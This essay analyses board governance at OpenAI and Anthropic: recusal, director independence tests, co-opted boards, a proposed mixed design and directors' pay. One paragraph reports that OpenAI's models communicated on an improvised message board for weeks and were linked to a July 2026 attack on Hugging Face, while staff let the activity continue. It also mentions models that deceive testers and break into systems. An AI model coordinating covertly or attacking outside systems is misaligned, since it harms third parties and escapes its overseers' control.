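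Christiano faced a similar problem in government. An official responsible for AI safety could hardly avoid matters involving Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Even if he left those to colleagues, his judgments about OpenAI or Google could help or hurt Anthropic, their competitor.

The resignations ended both conflicts, but the Trust lost a lot of knowledge. Stein-Perlman described the two men as its AI safety experts and found that Anthropic had replaced neither by the end of May 2024, which left three trustees. Two years later, a commenter on the same post listed the trustees as Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and thought they knew less about alignment than about foreign policy and economics. The Trust could have reduced this loss by choosing possible successors in advance, since the remaining trustees elect new ones and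 Anthropic had set terms of only one year.

### Paul Christiano's two roles in 2026

When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, he remained a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute. A footnote to the Foundation's announcement commits him "as a Senior Technical Advisor" to recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. That is his government title, so the recusal applies to his work at CAISI. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) also describes it as a recusal from government work. The recusal does not restrict him at OpenAI, where he sits on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

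The recusal is broad for good reason. If Christiano avoided only OpenAI's models, he could still evaluate Anthropic's, and a harsh finding would help the company he oversees. But the recusal is a serious loss for the government, because he had designed and run its tests of advanced models and can no longer take part in any of them. It is also unclear whether the recusal covers work on safety standards for all developers, which would bind OpenAI too. If it does, he can do little for the government, but if it doesn't, an overseer of OpenAI can help write the rules that OpenAI must follow.

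The Foundation's announcement includes no matching recusal on the OpenAI side. If the SSC had to decide whether to give CAISI early access to a model or whether to dispute a CAISI finding, Christiano would have duties to both parties. Ordinary recusal could handle this conflict, because his colleagues could make those few decisions without him. Any confidential facts he may have learned about competitors' models through government testing would be harder to manage, because he would still know them even if he stayed out of future tests.

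Christiano also has personal ties to a competitor. Financial News reports that he once lived with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. An old friendship and a former unpaid role do not seem like good reasons to exclude him from OpenAI's safety decisions, most of which do not depend on what Anthropic does. If the committee considers a coordinated slowdown with Anthropic, he should at least remind his colleagues of the connection.

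### When the expert has the conflict

Recusal does the most harm when the person who must leave the room understands the subject best. If Christiano's broad government recusal applied at OpenAI instead, his seat on the SSC would be useless. A waiting period would also have kept him from contributing. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. If he had left government in September 2026 and then waited three years, he could not have joined the board until that whole period was over. He acknowledges that these are rough personal estimates, and someone who considers the risk remote would find the wait more reasonable. But anyone who takes the estimates seriously has to weigh the appearance of a conflict against the loss of his advice during the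 years when he thinks it matters most.

A board can keep some of a conflicted person's expertise by treating her as a witness. She explains the test results, answers questions with her conflict on the record, and leaves before the others deliberate and vote. This works well for factual questions, such as whether a test could have missed a dangerous ability, provided the others can judge her answers. If they can't, they may adopt her view, and her recusal will change little. As a witness, she also cannot insist that the board discuss a problem it would rather ignore.

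A committee can exclude a conflicted expert much more easily if it has a second expert who does not share the conflict. If Christiano had to leave an SSC discussion about CAISI, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning researcher, could still question OpenAI's managers about the technical evidence.

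## Whether fixed tests improve oversight

A board turns to recusal or resignation only after someone has decided that a director's tie is serious. OpenAI's directors decide this about one another in almost every case, while the stock exchanges settle the clearest cases by rule. The argument for giving AI companies more fixed rules rests on four claims:

1. Directors judge their colleagues' ties too leniently.
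2. Outsiders cannot check these judgments, because boards keep their reasons private.
3. The authors of a rule can list most of the ties that matter in advance.
4. The people whom a list would exclude are worth less to the board than the bias it would avoid.

A list does better only if all four conditions hold. Even if boards are lenient and secretive, the list must also catch the important ties without driving away the people who understand the technology.

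### Do directors go easy on one another?

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind* (Nili 2017) gives several reasons to expect boards to be lenient when they judge a colleague's independence. A listed company normally needs a majority of independent directors, so a board that decides a colleague isn't independent may have to recruit a replacement. Directors who have served together for years tend to like one another, and they notice facts that confirm their good opinion of a colleague more readily than facts that contradict it. They are also reluctant to question what the board has always accepted.

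His main example is Nike, which made Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, its lead independent director in June 2016. Ten weeks later the two companies announced a joint watch and described it as the latest result of a long-standing partnership. Apple likewise counted Bob Iger as independent while he ran Disney, with which Apple often did business. Apple told investors only that it considered the dealings at arm's length and did not believe Iger had a material interest in them.

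These examples are suggestive, but they don't show that either board judged wrongly. A watch was a small matter for a company of Apple's size, and Cook had little reason to go easy on Nike's managers because of it. The existing fixed tests wouldn't have changed the result either. The New York Stock Exchange's limit on business payments would have been 2% of Apple's revenue, or several billion dollars.

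Nobody seems to have measured leniency directly. In 2016 the 100 companies that Nili surveyed had 1,062 directors and called 896 of them independent, or 84%. That share is high, but companies that need independent directors presumably look for people who will qualify. A defender of boards could add that directors know facts outsiders don't and have reputations to protect. Close relationships can even help a board, because people who trust one another speak more openly.

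Relying on reputation is a problem because boards rarely face consequences for a generous finding. Nili points out that stockholders cannot sue merely because a company broke an exchange's rules, and that neither the exchanges nor the SEC has shown much interest in checking boards' findings. Directors thus have a clear motive for leniency and face little risk of punishment. This makes the claim plausible, and more so at a company like OpenAI, where several of the directors making the findings have similar ties themselves.

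### Can outsiders check the board's reasons?

There is better evidence that boards keep their reasons private. Nili's survey covered the 50 largest US companies by revenue and 50 much smaller ones. In 2016, 78 of the 100 told investors only what the rules required. The companies disclosed a transaction or relationship for 23% of the directors they called independent (31% at the large companies and 5% at the small ones), and 46 companies disclosed nothing about any of their independent directors.

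A company with nothing to disclose would look the same as one hiding something. Nili thinks it extremely unlikely that so many whole boards had no relevant ties, since similar companies reported some. This is convincing for the 13 very large companies that disclosed nothing, since they probably did some business with their directors' employers, but less so for the 33 small ones.

Lawsuits occasionally reveal connections that a company did not disclose. One independent director of the bank J.P. Morgan Chase ran the United Negro College Fund, and the bank's chief executive was a trustee of that charity, so each helped oversee the other's work. The bank's annual statement to stockholders did not mention this, and it came up only when stockholders sued.

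Secrecy is a good argument for making boards publish their reasons, but not obviously for fixed tests. That connection would not have disqualified the charity's president under the tests, while disclosing it in a sentence would have let investors decide for themselves. A supporter of fixed tests can reply that publication alone achieves little if nobody has both the power and the motive to respond. The public, which is supposed to benefit from OpenAI's mission, has no vote, whereas stockholders in an ordinary company can vote against a director whose ties worry them.

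A fixed test also helps outsiders only if they can see the facts it depends on. They can check the rule that keeps Zico Kolter off the company's board, because board seats are public. But hardly anyone outside OpenAI and BNY can find out what the bank pays for AI services, so a limit on such payments would leave the public relying on the company's word, just as it does now. If a rule is meant to let outsiders check oversight, it should refer to jobs, family relationships and board seats more than to sums of money.

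### Which ties can a list catch?

Some gaps in the present lists would be easy to fill. Rodrigues (2008), in *The Fetishization of Independence*, notes that the exchanges' rules cover money from the company and family ties to its managers, but not financial ties between directors and managers. The chairman of the compensation committee at the health insurer UnitedHealth counted as independent although he had financial ties to the chief executive, whose pay the committee set. The exchanges could close this gap by adding one line to their rules.

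Friendship and shared background are much harder to list. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, tested whether they matter at Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005. They looked for five things a director might share with the chief executive: attending the same university at about the same time, military service, region of birth, academic discipline and industry. A director with at least two of these links counted as socially dependent. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent, but only 62% were when social ties also counted.

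In *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, the law professor Tung (2011) reports that boards with a socially independent majority paid their chief executives $3.3 million less on average, in a sample where average pay was $12.8 million. Boards that were independent only in the usual sense showed no statistically significant reduction in pay compared with other boards. After a 20% fall in the share price, a chief executive's pay dropped by 10.2% less if the board was socially dependent. The extra pay was associated with worse results in later years, which counts against the innocent explanation that companies with difficult businesses need both friendly advisers and expensive managers.

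Tung points out that Hwang and Kim did not control for some other sources of influence, such as how many directors had joined under the current chief executive. Effects they attribute to shared background may therefore have other causes.

Even if the result is exactly right, it would make a bad rule for an AI company. The rule would exclude a computer scientist who had worked in AI, just for sharing a discipline and an industry with many of the people who run AI companies, but would probably allow a retired food executive who couldn't follow a test report. Tung doubts that any workable definition could cover all the experiences that might bias a director, and expects every attempt to exclude some people it shouldn't and miss some it should. He suggests relying more on judges who examine the facts afterwards, as Strine did in *Oracle*. That is reasonable when the harm is an overpriced merger,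 for which a court can award damages, but less so when it is the release of a dangerous model.

### Directors who joined under the current chief executive

A director's starting date is far easier to check than her friendships, and it may be just as informative. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, called directors "co-opted" if they joined after the current chief executive took office, on the theory that a chief executive usually influences who gets a seat. In their sample of large, medium-sized and small listed US companies from 1996 to 2010, an average of 47% of a board was co-opted.

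Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company does badly. Coles and colleagues found that this link weakened by about two-thirds when the co-opted share of the board, meaning directors who joined after the chief executive took office, rose by one standard deviation (roughly the typical difference between companies). Chief executives with more co-opted boards also received higher pay and invested more in plant and equipment. The share of directors who were formally independent explained little of this. Supervision tended to be closer when more of the directors were both independent and on the board before the chief executive arrived.

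Successful chief executives may last longer and so accumulate directors who joined after them. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with a measure that removed the effect of the chief executive's tenure, and the results were similar. They also used the exchange rules that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a federal law passed after accounting scandals such as Enron's. Companies without an independent majority had to appoint new directors, which raised the co-opted share for reasons unrelated to performance. The results mostly held. One remaining weakness is that the study treated every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed, because companies seldom admit to firing anyone.

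The rules themselves produced co-opted directors, which is a problem for supporters of fixed tests. Companies met the requirement by appointing directors who had no listed ties but who joined under the chief executive they were supposed to supervise. *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that the number of independent but co-opted directors doubled at companies that had lacked an independent majority. The post, by Miah, Hasan and Mollah, also summarizes a newer study of 5,585 company-years between 2012 and 2022. In that study, companies with co-opted boards had about 0.8% more defenses against hostile takeovers, whether or not the co-opted directors counted as independent.

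OpenAI's board looks heavily co-opted by this measure. Seven of its nine directors, all except Sam Altman and Adam D'Angelo, joined either when Altman returned in November 2023 or after that. Dario Amodei has been chief executive of Anthropic since it began, so every outside director there counts as co-opted.

A director's starting date matters only as a proxy for whether the chief executive helped choose them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chose Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, so Anthropic's directors may owe Amodei less than their starting dates suggest. The OpenAI Foundation's board, on which Altman sits, chooses OpenAI's directors. A rule could address this directly by barring the chief executive from proposing, interviewing or voting on candidates for the board. Because it would restrict how directors are chosen rather than who can serve, it wouldn't exclude any experts.

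### Staying just under the limit

Any rule with a threshold gives people a reason to stop just short of it. If $120,000 in consulting fees disqualifies a director, a company that wants to keep her goodwill can pay her $119,000 every year, and the board can truthfully report that she passed the test. The company could also give her institute a grant, hire her cousin, or promise her a contract for after the look-back period ends.

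Setting the limit at zero removes the first of these options, as the SEC already does for consulting fees to audit committee members. A zero limit works for money paid to the director because she can easily refuse it. Applied to dealings with her employer, it would be too strict, since it would disqualify a university professor whose department had bought a few subscriptions. Some arrangements will therefore always fall outside the list, and somebody will have to judge them.

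There is good evidence that companies satisfy fixed definitions of independence on paper. When the exchanges began to require independent majorities, some companies had to change their directors, but others kept the same people because the new definition counted some previously non-independent directors as independent. The finance researcher Donald Bowen observes in *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that these boards became more independent in law, while their directors' relationships with the chief executive barely changed.

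The third claim is about half true. A list can reliably detect employment, pay, close family ties and work for a rival, but not gratitude, admiration or an old friendship. These may be the stronger influences on a director who is wealthy enough to ignore a consulting fee.

### What a board loses by excluding people

Whether exclusion is worthwhile depends on how much a conflicted expert holds back. Suppose an expert would notice 60% of the dangerous flaws in test results, and a director new to the field would notice 30%. If the expert's ties lead her to keep quiet about a third of the flaws she notices, she still reports 40% of all the flaws to the board, more than the newcomer would. She becomes the worse choice only if she keeps quiet about more than half of those she notices. An expert without the ties would be better than either of them, so the case for exclusion is stronger if the company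 can find one.

The most serious practical objection to strict tests is that few people know frontier AI. Fan and Nguyen map the overlapping investments that venture capital firms and large technology companies have made in the leading AI startups, and call the result an insulated bubble. Many people with first-hand knowledge of the newest models have worked for one of these companies, invested in one, or accepted its research funding. A rule that excluded them all might leave a board made up of lawyers and retired executives.

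However, a board of nine might need only two or three experts, and a director who fails an independence test can usually still serve as one of the minority who are not independent. She loses her seat only if every member must be independent, as on a safety committee with a strict rule. The pool of independent experts is small, but OpenAI found two researchers, Kolter and Paul Christiano, who hold no seat on the company's board and appear to have no commercial ties to it.

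Studies of ordinary companies give no general reason to think that more independence improves results. In *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, Bhagat and Black (1998) carried out the first large long-term study of the question, covering big American companies. They measured independence as the share of independent directors minus the share of insiders. Companies whose boards were more independent did not perform better. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but they found no evidence that this helped.

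A simple comparison like this can mislead, because a company may change its board in response to poor performance. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, addressed this problem by focusing on companies that new rules had forced to add outsiders. They compared performance in 2000, before most of the changes, with performance in 2005. On average the added directors made no difference, which agrees with the earlier work. But their effect was positive at some companies and negative at others, depending on how hard it was for an outsider to learn about the company.

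The researchers estimated that difficulty from the forecasts of stock analysts. If few analysts followed a company, or if their forecasts disagreed with one another or turned out to be wrong, information was probably costly to get. Tung gives the results of a 10% increase in the share of independent directors:

| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies where information was cheapest | Quarter where it was most costly |
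|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's Q (market value relative to the cost of replacing the company's assets) | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

As Tung says, analysts' forecast errors are a rough measure of what directors know, because a director can ask for papers that analysts never see. A company can also influence the forecasts by choosing how much guidance it gives. Still, the pattern is consistent with the case of the retired food executive, who didn't know when to object even though he was free to do so.

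Bowen's comparison of relabeled and replaced directors supports the same conclusion and is the closest to a direct test of a fixed definition. He argues that chance effectively determined which companies could relabel their directors. The companies that could relabel significantly outperformed those that had to change their boards, and devoted a 28.3% higher share of their investment to research, development and acquisitions. Bowen attributes much of the difference to the knowledge that departing directors took with them. If he is right, fixed tests can harm companies, at least by investors' standards, when they force out directors who know the business.

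Other evidence suggests that investors value independent directors after all. Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The value of independent directors*, studied how share prices changed when directors died suddenly, since such deaths have nothing to do with how a company is doing. They collected 229 such deaths from 1994 to 2007, including those of 108 independent directors. Share prices fell by 0.85% on average after an independent director's death. For a company of average size in the sample, that was a loss of about $35 million, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011).

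The falls were smaller when the director had served for a long time. They were also about 1.8 percentage points smaller when the director had joined under the current chief executive, which fits the findings of Coles and colleagues. The price fell further if the director had chaired the board, served on the audit committee or held the deciding vote. These are investors' guesses about a director's worth, made within days from limited information, but they suggest that investors distinguish among directors with the same formal label.

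Directors' influence may matter as well as their independence. *Powerful Independent Directors* measured how well connected each independent director was to other business leaders, and found that a director's sudden death reduced the company's value significantly only when the director was well connected. The researchers think well-connected directors get better information and are more credible when they challenge a chief executive. A test that treated every professional connection as a threat to independence could therefore exclude the directors most able to resist management.

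The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much oversight depends on information. OpenAI's models had been communicating on an improvised message board since May, as Not For Private Gain recounts, and on 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that it did not have to be stopped. Nobody outside the company knows whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) heard about any of this before the attack. If it didn't, its members' freedom from commercial ties made no difference. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee's part-time members with their oversight.

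The fourth claim is therefore too general. Excluding a conflicted director is worthwhile if a replacement with comparable knowledge is available, or if staff and outside advisers can supply the knowledge the replacement lacks. Otherwise, the exclusion may make the board easier to mislead.

### Why findings about profit transfer only partly

These researchers judged boards by profits, share prices, executive pay, dismissals or takeover defenses. None of these measures shows whether a board would delay a dangerous model. If independent directors did their job well at an AI company, the company might release its models later and earn less, which a study like Bhagat and Black's would record as poor performance. The share price might even rise after the sudden death of a cautious director because she had been effective.

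Some results could mean the opposite at a public benefit corporation. Miah and his colleagues regard takeover defenses as a sign of weak oversight, because the threat of a takeover keeps managers in line. The Trust's power to elect most of Anthropic's directors also makes a hostile takeover harder, but it protects the mission from a buyer who cares only about returns. Bowen treats higher spending on research as a benefit of keeping experienced directors, but more research is not always better at a company whose research may be dangerous.

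Catastrophes are also rare, so a board's safety record is harder to judge than profits, which can be measured every quarter. A company may go ten years without a disaster because its directors were careful or because it was lucky, and researchers would need far more AI companies than exist to tell the difference.

The evidence about how directors behave toward chief executives carries over best to public-benefit AI companies. A board that won't dismiss a chief executive for losing money seems unlikely to dismiss one who takes risks with safety but may be making everyone richer. The finding that co-opted boards approve more investment is also worrying at a company where investment means larger and more capable models. A director needs good information to judge a safety report, just as she does to judge a merger. These are inferences from ordinary companies, and nobody has tested them on boards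 with a safety mission.

### Two critics of formal independence

Rodrigues argues that independence is only a lack of ties, not a virtue in itself, and that a part-time director with no ties is not inherently better at running a company than an insider who knows it well. She thinks independent directors are useful only where a conflict exists, and she prefers the Delaware judges' focus on a particular conflict to the stock exchanges' general label of independence.

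Rodrigues's cautionary example is Hewlett-Packard, where seven of the ten directors were independent. They included a chairwoman who had studied books on governance and attended workshops for directors. Within a month, leaks from the board and a feud between directors had led to a scandal and the chairwoman's resignation. Rodrigues would still put independent directors on the committees that supervise the accounts, set executives' pay and choose new directors, because managers have an obvious personal interest in all three.

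Her reasoning supports more independence at OpenAI and Anthropic than at an ordinary company. Investors' returns and the public purpose can conflict whenever the board considers releasing a model, raising money or signing a large contract, so the conflicts that justify independent directors arise much more often. Her reasoning also implies that different committees need different tests. A friend of the chief executive is a poor choice for the compensation committee but may do little harm on the audit committee. A director who owns a lot of the company's stock may be a good judge of executive pay but a poor judge of whether to delay a profitable model.

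Nili criticizes how companies apply the "independent" label. He thinks the present system gives boards too much discretion and investors too little information, has courts examine ties too late, and does too little to enforce the rules. He also notes that a director's independence can change even if nothing in her own career does. Suppose she used to run company A and now sits on the board of company B. If B then hires her former deputy at A as its chief executive, she will be supervising an old protégé.

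He proposes keeping the fixed exclusions with adjustments, having someone independent verify boards' findings, and making companies disclose everything they considered before calling a director independent. He reasons that investors differ in how much they worry about a given tie, so each should have the facts and decide. This works less well for a company with a public mission, because most of the people the mission is supposed to protect own no shares. The disclosures would need to reach someone who can act for those people, such as an attorney general or Anthropic's trustees.

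Neither better lists nor fuller disclosure would ensure that a director thinks for herself. Hill and Nili (2024), in *Independence Reconceived*, argue that a lack of ties "fails as a litmus test" for independence, because boards also need to avoid approving mistakes that managers make in good faith. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Director Independence Reconceived* (2024) says a director should ask what managers might be missing, not only whether they are acting selfishly. This applies to AI companies, where managers who sincerely believe a model is safe can be as wrong as managers who are hiding something. But the habit of asking such questions is almost impossible to write into a rule, so those who choose directors have to look for it in a candidate's record.

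### A short list, published reasons and named exceptions

Fixed tests and judgment each have strengths, which suggests combining them. A mixed design would prohibit a few ties outright, require a published judgment on every other significant tie, and allow a company to openly seat a valuable person despite a conflict. The exchanges already combine fixed tests with judgment, but boards can keep most of their reasons private, and the exchanges' fixed tests rely heavily on sums of money that outsiders can't see.

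For a mission-bound AI company, the absolute bars might exclude the following people from counting as independent:

- current employees, people who left the company within the past three years, and close relatives of its executives;
- anyone who accepts money from the company other than fees for serving on the board;
- anyone who works for, advises or owns a substantial stake in a direct competitor.

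For members of a safety committee, the list could also include stock in the company, which Anthropic already forbids its trustees to hold.

These bars would have settled some of the cases already described. Altman and Daniela Amodei would not count as independent, and neither would Reid Hoffman once he had co-founded Inflection, whether or not he played down his role there. The bars would not affect Christiano, whose ties are a government post and an old friendship. Before Elon Musk started his own AI company, they probably would not have applied to Shivon Zilis either, because she worked for his other businesses and the crucial relationship was private.

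The published judgment would cover directors' ties to customers, suppliers and friends. For Robin Vince, OpenAI might publish a rough account of his bank's purchases, name the board decisions that could affect them, and explain why it thought the tie did or did not matter. It would need to review each judgment every year, and again whenever a director changed jobs or their company signed a large contract.

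The rule should list the questions the board has to answer, because a general duty to give reasons would not be enough. Most of the companies in Nili's survey met such a duty with a sentence or two, and a board could easily write that it had considered all relevant circumstances and found no material relationship. Someone other than the board should also be able to reject its answers. At OpenAI, this could be the two Foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board. At Anthropic, it could be the trustees, at least for the directors they did not choose.

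Publication may deter good candidates who don't want to expose their finances or friendships to hostile strangers, and customers may not want competitors to know what they pay. To reduce these problems, a company could publish ranges instead of exact figures and let directors report sensitive personal ties in confidence to the reviewers, who would publish only their conclusions. Outsiders would see less, but they would still know that a named person had examined the facts. A candidate who won't accept even that much scrutiny is probably a poor choice to oversee such a powerful company.

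Named exceptions would deal with the shortage of experts. The board would admit that a director was not independent, explain why it wanted her anyway, and set a date to reconsider. OpenAI could say, for example, that Bret Taylor's company depends on its models, but that his experience of building products with them justifies accepting the conflict. This would be more honest than calling him independent, and the other directors would know when to treat his advice with caution. Boards would also feel less pressure to be lenient, because a director found not to be independent would no longer be expected to leave.

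A board could make exceptions for everyone it likes. To reduce this risk, a director with an exception should not count toward the independent majority, and no committee should have more than one such director. Nasdaq allows a similar exception for one member of a nominating committee in exceptional circumstances. With these limits, a board that wanted several conflicted directors would still need enough independent ones to outvote them.

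No study has tested this combination, and the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. Nili's survey supports requiring specific disclosures, and the work on co-opted boards supports keeping the chief executive out of appointments. The case for the absolute bars rests more on common sense, since studies of formal independence have found little benefit on average. The bars are worth having mainly because they are easy to apply and hard to dispute, and because a short list excludes few people a board would want.

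The design would not help directors understand what they are overseeing. Fan and Nguyen propose a legal requirement that every AI startup have a board-level safety committee. Such a committee would need its own technical staff, chosen by its members instead of management. Otherwise, its independent members would still depend on management for most of their information.

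## Whether directors should be paid at all

A safety committee with its own technical staff would depend less on management, but its members would still need time to read the test results and argue about them. OpenAI's outside directors did this work without pay for most of its history, but in 2024 the company paid all of them.

### What OpenAI has paid its directors

OpenAI's nonprofit reports its directors' pay each year on Form 990, and ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects the figures from 2016 to 2024. The figures include pay from related organizations, meaning the businesses the nonprofit controls. The table leaves out Sam Altman and the directors who were OpenAI employees.

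| Year | Outside directors with pay | Outside directors listed at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | None | Elon Musk |
| 2017 | None | Musk, Holden Karnofsky |
| 2018 | None | Musk, Karnofsky, Sue Yoon, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley |
| 2019 | None | Karnofsky, Yoon, D'Angelo, McCauley, Reid Hoffman |
| 2020 | Shivon Zilis, $200,000 | Karnofsky, D'Angelo, McCauley, Hoffman |
| 2021 | Zilis, $100,000; Will Hurd, $67,433 | Karnofsky, D'Angelo, McCauley, Hoffman, Helen Toner |
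| 2022 | Zilis, $75,000; Hurd, $75,000 | D'Angelo, McCauley, Hoffman, Toner |
| 2023 | None | D'Angelo, McCauley, Hoffman, Toner, Zilis, Hurd, Bret Taylor, Larry Summers |
| 2024 | Summers, $143,702; D'Angelo, Taylor and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, $140,000 each; Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, $127,500 each; Paul Nakasone, $99,030; Zico Kolter, $53,494 | None |

Zilis was the first outside director to be paid. In its 2020 filing, OpenAI reported that the nonprofit itself paid her $200,000 for an average of ten hours a week, or about $385 an hour. It listed the unpaid outside directors at three hours a week. The longer hours suggest she did more than ordinary board work.

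OpenAI's count of independent directors also suggests that Zilis's $200,000 was not a board fee. OpenAI reported that four of its eight voting directors were independent. Three of the others (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) worked for OpenAI, so the fourth was presumably Zilis, the only paid outsider. Reasonable board fees do not affect independence on Form 990, so her $200,000 was probably for consulting or similar work, although some other dealing with OpenAI could also explain the count.

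The later payments look more like an ordinary fee. Hurd, a former congressman, joined the board in May 2021 and received $67,433, almost exactly a $100,000 annual fee prorated for the rest of that year. Zilis received $100,000. Both then received $75,000 in 2022 and nothing in 2023, although each served for part of that year. In 2022, OpenAI may have cut their shared rate or stopped paying it after nine months. Neither explains why Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University who also joined in 2021, received nothing.

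By 2024 directors' fees were normal. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year lists eight outside directors at five hours a week each, with all their pay coming from related organizations. A director who received $140,000 for 260 hours earned about $540 an hour. The fees did not depend only on time served. Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman both joined in March, but Desmond-Hellmann received as much as D'Angelo, who served all year. Seligman received $12,500 less than either of them. Extra fees for committee work might explain the difference.

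The hourly rate is only as accurate as the estimate of hours. Eight people with different committee duties are unlikely to have worked exactly the same amount. A director who worked ten hours a week would have earned about $270 an hour.

In its 2024 filing, OpenAI also counted eight of its nine voting directors as independent under the form's test. Altman was the ninth, so those eight must be the people who received fees from related organizations. OpenAI therefore appears to treat such fees as ordinary board pay that leaves a director independent. The form's instructions are unclear on this point, but the reading is reasonable if the fees were for board work and were not excessive.

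Every outside director except Kolter received more in direct pay than Altman, whose reported salary was $65,638, plus $48,036 in other compensation. His total in 2023 was $76,001 (Carson and Metz, 2024, *OpenAI CEO received $76,001 in pay last year, filing shows*). Altman has investments in OpenAI's suppliers, so his small salary is a poor measure of how much he stands to gain from the company's decisions. An outside director's lack of pay can be just as poor a measure of what that director stands to gain.

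OpenAI has since filed its return for 2025. According to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation's stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of that year, and it made about $41 million in grants during the year. ProPublica's newest figures for individual directors are still for 2024.

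### Does a fee buy time and attention?

The most practical argument for pay is that the work takes time. A director with a full-time job can usually manage a few meetings a year without pay, but she is less likely to spend a weekend reading a technical report on whether a new model can deceive its testers. If the company pays her, she can turn down other work, and the chair can reasonably complain if she arrives unprepared.

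OpenAI's filings are consistent with the argument that pay leads directors to work more hours, but don't establish it. Outside directors' reported hours rose from three a week in 2020 to five in 2024, when all of them received fees. But the work had also grown, so the directors might have put in the extra hours without pay. In May 2024, for example, OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee, which spent 90 days preparing recommendations on safety and governance.

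Even five hours a week, or six and a half ordinary working weeks a year, is not much time to oversee a company whose models can break into other organizations' systems. If OpenAI wanted its safety committee members to work one full day a week, or about 400 hours a year, the 2024 rate would imply a fee of roughly $215,000. Few people with other jobs would work that many hours unpaid.

There is some direct evidence that fees affect directors' behavior. Listed US companies must disclose which directors attended fewer than 75% of their meetings. In *Do directors perform for pay?* (2008), the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira found that directors at these companies were less likely to fall below that level when the fee for attending a board meeting was higher.

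This result is surprising because the fees averaged only about $1,000 a meeting, a trivial amount to most directors of large companies. Even a small payment may make a meeting feel like an obligation instead of a favor. Or companies with higher meeting fees may also take attendance more seriously in other ways. Attendance is also a weak measure of oversight, because a director can attend every meeting without reading the papers.

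The study also doesn't show that a large fixed fee works better than a small one. A director on a yearly retainer receives the same amount whether or not she prepares carefully. If the company wants to buy directors' attention, it should say how many hours it expects, record attendance, and decline to reappoint directors who don't do the work. Otherwise, a fee might only make an undemanding seat more attractive.

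### Pay and clear duties

Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and served unpaid on OpenAI's board, writes in his essay *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* (2022) that nonprofit boards in general have great power, little engagement, unclear responsibilities and almost no accountability. Their members can dismiss the chief executive, but they usually have other jobs, and it is often unclear what they should do between meetings. A company's stockholders can vote out a bad director, whereas the directors of many charities choose their own successors. He thinks boards should focus on a few duties, above all judging whether the right person is running the organization.

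Paying directors could help with two of these problems, because it can increase their engagement and gives the organization an occasion to define the job. A letter of appointment could state, for example, that a member of a safety committee must read the full results of certain tests, meet safety staff without managers present, and be available at short notice before a major release. It is harder to make such demands of a volunteer, who may feel she is already being generous.

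A board can give unpaid directors a written job description too, and the law requires them, like paid directors, to inform themselves before they vote. Pay also doesn't make a board accountable, because someone still has to notice that a director is doing the job badly and be willing to replace her. At OpenAI, that responsibility falls mainly on the Foundation's board, whose members would often be judging themselves.

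### Who can afford to serve for nothing

An unpaid board favors people who already have money, or whose employers let them do board work during working hours. OpenAI's unpaid directors included Elon Musk, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo. Such people have valuable experience, but they also tend to own companies and investments that an AI developer's decisions can affect. An unpaid seat can therefore attract candidates with larger conflicts of interest than a fee would have created. Hoffman left the board because of his interests in AI companies, including a direct competitor.

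An unpaid board can recruit people who are neither founders nor investors. Toner, who worked at a university research center, served for about two years without pay. We don't know how many others declined or never considered the role because they could not spare the time. The loss is probably greatest among mid-career people who have to earn a living, a group that includes many of those who understand current AI systems best.

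Pay can also make a director less dependent on another employer. Suppose a safety researcher spends four days a week at an institute that relies on grants from an investor in the AI company. If the board seat pays enough to replace her income from one or two of those days, she may be able to give up the conflicting work. If the seat pays nothing, she has to keep that work, and she may worry about offending the investor whenever she votes on a release.

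Pay can make a director more independent if it lets her give up outside work that might influence her. If she keeps her old job and adds a fee to it, she has two sources of income that could influence her instead of one. A company that justifies pay on these grounds should ask candidates which outside work the fee would allow them to drop. The argument is weaker for a wealthy director who doesn't intend to drop any.

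A fixed fee for everyone also pays people who don't need the money. Under OpenAI's 2024 scale, D'Angelo, who had served unpaid for six years, received the same amount as Taylor, the chief executive of another technology company. Paying only those who ask would save money, but it would create an awkward distinction between paid and unpaid directors, and the paid ones might feel they had to justify their cost. A better compromise is to offer everyone the same fee and let any director refuse it.

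### When a director needs the fee

The most serious objection to pay is that a director may come to depend on the fee. An academic who earns $180,000 a year and receives another $140,000 from the board would get 44% of her income from the fee. If she expects the chief executive or the other directors to resist her reappointment after a difficult vote, she has a substantial reason to avoid such a vote. The same fee would hardly matter to a director with $50 million in savings.

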